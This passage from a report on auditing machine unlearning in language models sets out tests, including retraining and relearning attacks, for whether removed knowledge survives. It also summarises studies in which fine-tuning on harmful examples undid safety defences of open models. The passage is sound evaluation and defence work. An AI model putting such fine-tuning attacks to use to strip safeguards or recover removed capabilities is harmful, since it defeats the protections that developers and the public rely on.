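Before unlearning, the developer should hold out some facts, as Deeb and Roger did. Each test should start from a fresh copy of the unlearned model, with the same treatment applied to the original model as a control. *Position* (2026), which argues that people overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models, and *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) both recommend comparing the results with those of a model retrained without the forget set.

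1. Measure general ability, with at least one test that requires written answers. If the model does badly, stop. If training on general text repairs the model, start again with the repaired version.
2. Ask about the removed subject in three ways: by the probability of each answer letter, by the probability of each answer's text, and by free-text replies without options. Keep the best score. A never-trained model also gets its best score of the three.
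3. Fine-tune the model on text about something else, such as recipes or school maths, then repeat the general and subject tests.
4. Retrain the model on one part of the forgotten facts and test it on the held-out part.
5. Retrain the model on the forgotten material itself, measure it at many points, and draw its curve beside that of a never-trained model.

The tests that need little compute come first because a positive result on one of them can end the audit. If a model ranks most of the right answers first without retraining, and a never-trained model doesn't, there's no need to measure a relearning curve. The table shows what each outcome supports.

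| Test | High score, or fast relearning | Low score, or slow relearning |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | The later tests are meaningful | Low scores on the subject may only reflect damage |
| Three answer formats | The weights hold some of the information, if a never-trained model does worse | The model doesn't reveal it in these formats |
| Unrelated fine-tuning | Unlearning had suppressed some of the ability, if general ability and the original model's score didn't rise as much | General training doesn't undo whatever unlearning did |
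| Held-out facts | The facts were in the weights, if the retraining facts don't imply them | The facts are gone, or unlearning hid each one separately |
| Relearning curve | Something useful survived | The information is gone, or the weights have become slow to train |

The test on held-out facts should count as the strongest evidence for factual knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out that, because the facts are independent, a tester can retrain for much longer without worrying about teaching the answers. In the relearning test, retraining can itself teach what is being tested, so the curve is informative only until the never-trained model catches up. The curve is still the main evidence for skills that no one can split into independent facts, such as speaking Korean.

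### Why a failed recovery is weak evidence

When a test fails to recover a capability, it shows only that the methods tried didn't work, and published attempts have often been weak. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred for the best methods.

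The length of training is the easiest thing for an attacker to change. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defences against malicious fine-tuning to four open models, then trained each defended model on harmful examples for three full passes at each of three learning rates. All 72 resulting models were more harmful than when they started. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the harmfulness scores of the six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. There were exceptions, including one defence that held throughout on Zephyr-7B.

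These defences mostly protect a model's refusals, which are probably easier to undo than missing knowledge is to restore. The numbers therefore don't apply to unlearning, but the method does. Zloczower and colleagues adopt a rule from research on other kinds of attack of plotting the attack's success against its length and checking that doubling the length doesn't increase success.

Other settings matter as much as length. Zloczower and colleagues report that Qi and colleagues overturned the original conclusions about RepNoise and TAR by changing the random seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt template or the data. Feng and colleagues found that unlearned models tend to recover from fewer examples when the retraining text has the same format as the text used for unlearning, so a tester who tries only one format may miss the one that requires the fewest examples.

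A reasonable minimum for a retraining test is three learning rates, several random seeds, retraining text of at least two kinds and formats, and a training budget that doubles until the score stops rising. Papers should report budgets in tokens as well as steps, because a step can involve one document or hundreds. O'Brien and colleagues ran into this problem when comparing their attacks with earlier ones, which used different batch sizes, text lengths and models.

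Hossain and colleagues try 40 configurations for each pair of model and attack. They keep the most harmful result among those that lower the model's score on a harder version of MMLU by no more than 10%. Without this limit, the search might favour configurations that make a model agree to all requests but destroy its ability to understand them.

Searching this hard creates the opposite error, because the best of many noisy results is too high. On 200 four-option questions, a model that only guesses scores 25% on average, with a standard error of about 3 points. If the errors were independent, the best of 40 attempts would reach nearly 32% by luck. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reduces this effect by averaging accuracy over 3 or 10 passes at a time before taking the maximum. A tester can also choose the best configuration on half of the held-out facts and report its score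 on the other half, or give the never-trained model the same 40 attempts for comparison.

### When no never-trained model exists

If a developer added the knowledge by fine-tuning, the model from before that step can take the place of a never-trained one.

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* develops a test for this case that needs no further training. The tester invents facts of the same kind as the forgotten ones, which no model has ever seen. For every fact $i$, forgotten or invented, the tester computes how much less likely it is in the unlearned model than in the model from before fine-tuning:

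$$\Delta_i = \text{loss}_{unlearned}(i) - \text{loss}_{before}(i).$$

If the model has forgotten the unlearned facts, the changes should look alike for those facts and the invented ones. If the unlearned facts tend to have lower values than the invented ones, the model still knows something about them. Each value compares a fact with itself, so general damage to the model affects both groups and largely cancels out.

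A rank test checks whether the difference could be chance, but it needs enough invented facts. With $m$ forgotten and $n$ invented facts, the smallest p-value it can give is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{m+n}{m}}.$$

With four real facts and four invented ones, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. A tester who compares 20 unlearned models at once needs a p-value of at most $0.05/20 = 0.0025$, so this test couldn't detect remaining knowledge even in a model that had forgotten nothing. With four real facts and 16 invented ones, the smallest p-value is 1/4,845, or about 0.0002. Invented facts take little effort to write, so there is no good reason to use too few.

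Across 45 combinations of model and random seed, the test rejected the model that still had the knowledge every time and accepted a model retrained without it 44 times. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because only 28% of the 322 unlearned models that passed were statistically equivalent to models that had never learned the facts. The test is also unreliable when the forgotten facts are guessable. It rejected every unlearned model on TOFU, because the real answers are much easier than newly invented ones even for a model never trained on those facts.

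When the unlearned facts come from the original training, the test depends mostly on the held-out facts. A tester can check that the retraining facts don't imply the held-out ones by retraining a stand-in for a model that never learned the subject, such as a published model whose developers filtered it out or a model whose training data ends before the events. If retraining raises the stand-in's score on the held-out facts, the two sets of facts aren't independent. The stand-in will also differ from the original model in other ways, so a small gap between their scores is weak evidence.

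Comparing against one model that was never trained on the data to be forgotten may not be enough either. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, retraining the same model from the same data shifted the loss on individual facts by up to 0.8 to 2.9 nats, depending on the model family, even excluding the tenth of facts that shifted most. Comparing two or more such models with each other shows how large a difference must be to exceed the variation from retraining.

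### An audit of three models

Suppose a developer trains a small model on text that gives the year each of 1,000 lighthouses was first lit, then uses three different unlearning methods to make versions A, B and C. The developer also trains a version that never saw the lighthouse text. A tester holds out 200 of the lighthouses and uses multiple-choice questions with four options. All the numbers below are invented, and all except the written answers are percentages.

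| Test | Original | A | B | C | Never trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 65 | 64 | 63 | 31 | 65 |
| Written answers, out of 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 1.1 | 7.4 |
| Lighthouses, by answer letter | 80 | 27 | 29 | 26 | 30 |
| Lighthouses, by answer text | 78 | 52 | 30 | 25 | 31 |
| Lighthouses, free text | 70 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| By letter, after training on recipes | 80 | 61 | 29 | 26 | 30 |
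| By letter, after retraining on the other 800 | 82 | 74 | 31 | 27 | 32 |
| By letter, after 20 steps on these 200 | 88 | 75 | 35 | 26 | 34 |
| By letter, after 600 steps on these 200 | 99 | 98 | 90 | 33 | 91 |

On the standard multiple-choice test, the three unlearned models score almost the same, and all score slightly below the never-trained model, which can rule out a few implausible years.

Model A has only suppressed the years. The answer-text test was enough to show this, since A ranks the right answer's text first for 52% of the lighthouses. Recipes also bring back much of the rest, and retraining on other lighthouses gives a recovered share of $(74-27)/(80-27) = 0.89$. The same retraining moves the original and never-trained models by two points each, so it can't have taught A the answers.

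Model B matches the never-trained model in every row, including the relearning curve. With 200 questions, the margin of error on the difference between two scores near 30% is about 9 points, so B's true accuracy on the held-out facts could be up to 8 points higher than the never-trained model's, even though B scored one point lower. If B retained a share $k$ of the years and did as well as the never-trained model on the rest, its accuracy would be $0.32 + 0.68k$. An 8-point gain gives $k \approx 0.12$, so the audit can't rule out that B retained about one year in eight. A larger held-out set would reduce this uncertainty.

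The recovery tests can't show whether Model C still holds the years, because it can't hold a conversation or learn even the answers the tester shows it. In the lighthouse rows alone, C looks like the greatest success. None of the attacks recovers the years, and after 600 steps C still scores 33%, while the never-trained model has reached 91%. The first two rows are enough to reveal the problem. As a further safeguard, a tester can check that each model learns the facts used to retrain it, because an attack that can't teach a model new facts can't be expected to recover old ones.

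### What access allows

An outsider who can only send prompts through a company's service can run the general test and try different questions, formats and repeated sampling. Some services also report token probabilities or offer fine-tuning, which allows more of the procedure. These tests can show that a capability is still there, but not that it is gone. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* includes a model that kept all its knowledge but had a fixed penalty that made the answers it was meant to forget less likely. In 12 of 45 cases, this model passed every test that used only its outputs.

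For a model that stays on a company's servers, this may not matter much, because users face the same limits as the outsider. The company has the weights and can run all five tests privately. Its fine-tuning results are a cautious estimate of what unknown jailbreaks could do, as they were for 64 of the 65 models Che and colleagues tested. A company that offers fine-tuning to its customers also needs those results because customers could use fine-tuning to recover the capability.

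Open-weight models need the whole procedure before release, with budgets that match what a determined person could afford. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no evidence in public documents that leading developers of open models had thoroughly tested what their models could do with the safeguards removed.

### Wording the claim

Shankar and colleagues judge that no method they reviewed reliably achieves full removal. Most claims about unlearning should therefore describe the tests used, and their wording should match the evidence.

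| Evidence | Accurate wording |
|---|---|
| A lower score on one benchmark | "Accuracy on this benchmark fell from 80% to 27%." |
| Low scores in all formats, with general ability intact | "The model did not reveal this knowledge in response to the prompts we tried." |
| No return after unrelated fine-tuning | "Fine-tuning on these texts, up to this budget, did not restore the ability." |
| Held-out facts stay at the never-trained level | "Retraining on some of the facts did not bring back the others. Our test could have missed up to one fact in eight." |
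| Relearning no faster than a never-trained model | "In our tests, the model regained the ability no faster than a model that never had it." |
| Slow relearning, with nothing known about the information | "The strongest of our attacks needed this many tokens to restore the ability." |
| Recovery well beyond the controls | "Unlearning suppressed the ability, and the weights still hold at least part of the knowledge." |
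| A broken model | "The model is too damaged for us to tell." |

The word "removed" is justified only when a model has passed the general, held-out and relearning tests against a never-trained model and the attacks are described alongside the claim. "Permanently" and "cannot be recovered" are never accurate, since anyone can teach a working model the subject again. For model A, it is correct to say that retraining restored 89% of the lost accuracy, but not that the model kept 89% of the facts, because the accuracy figures being compared include some correct guesses.
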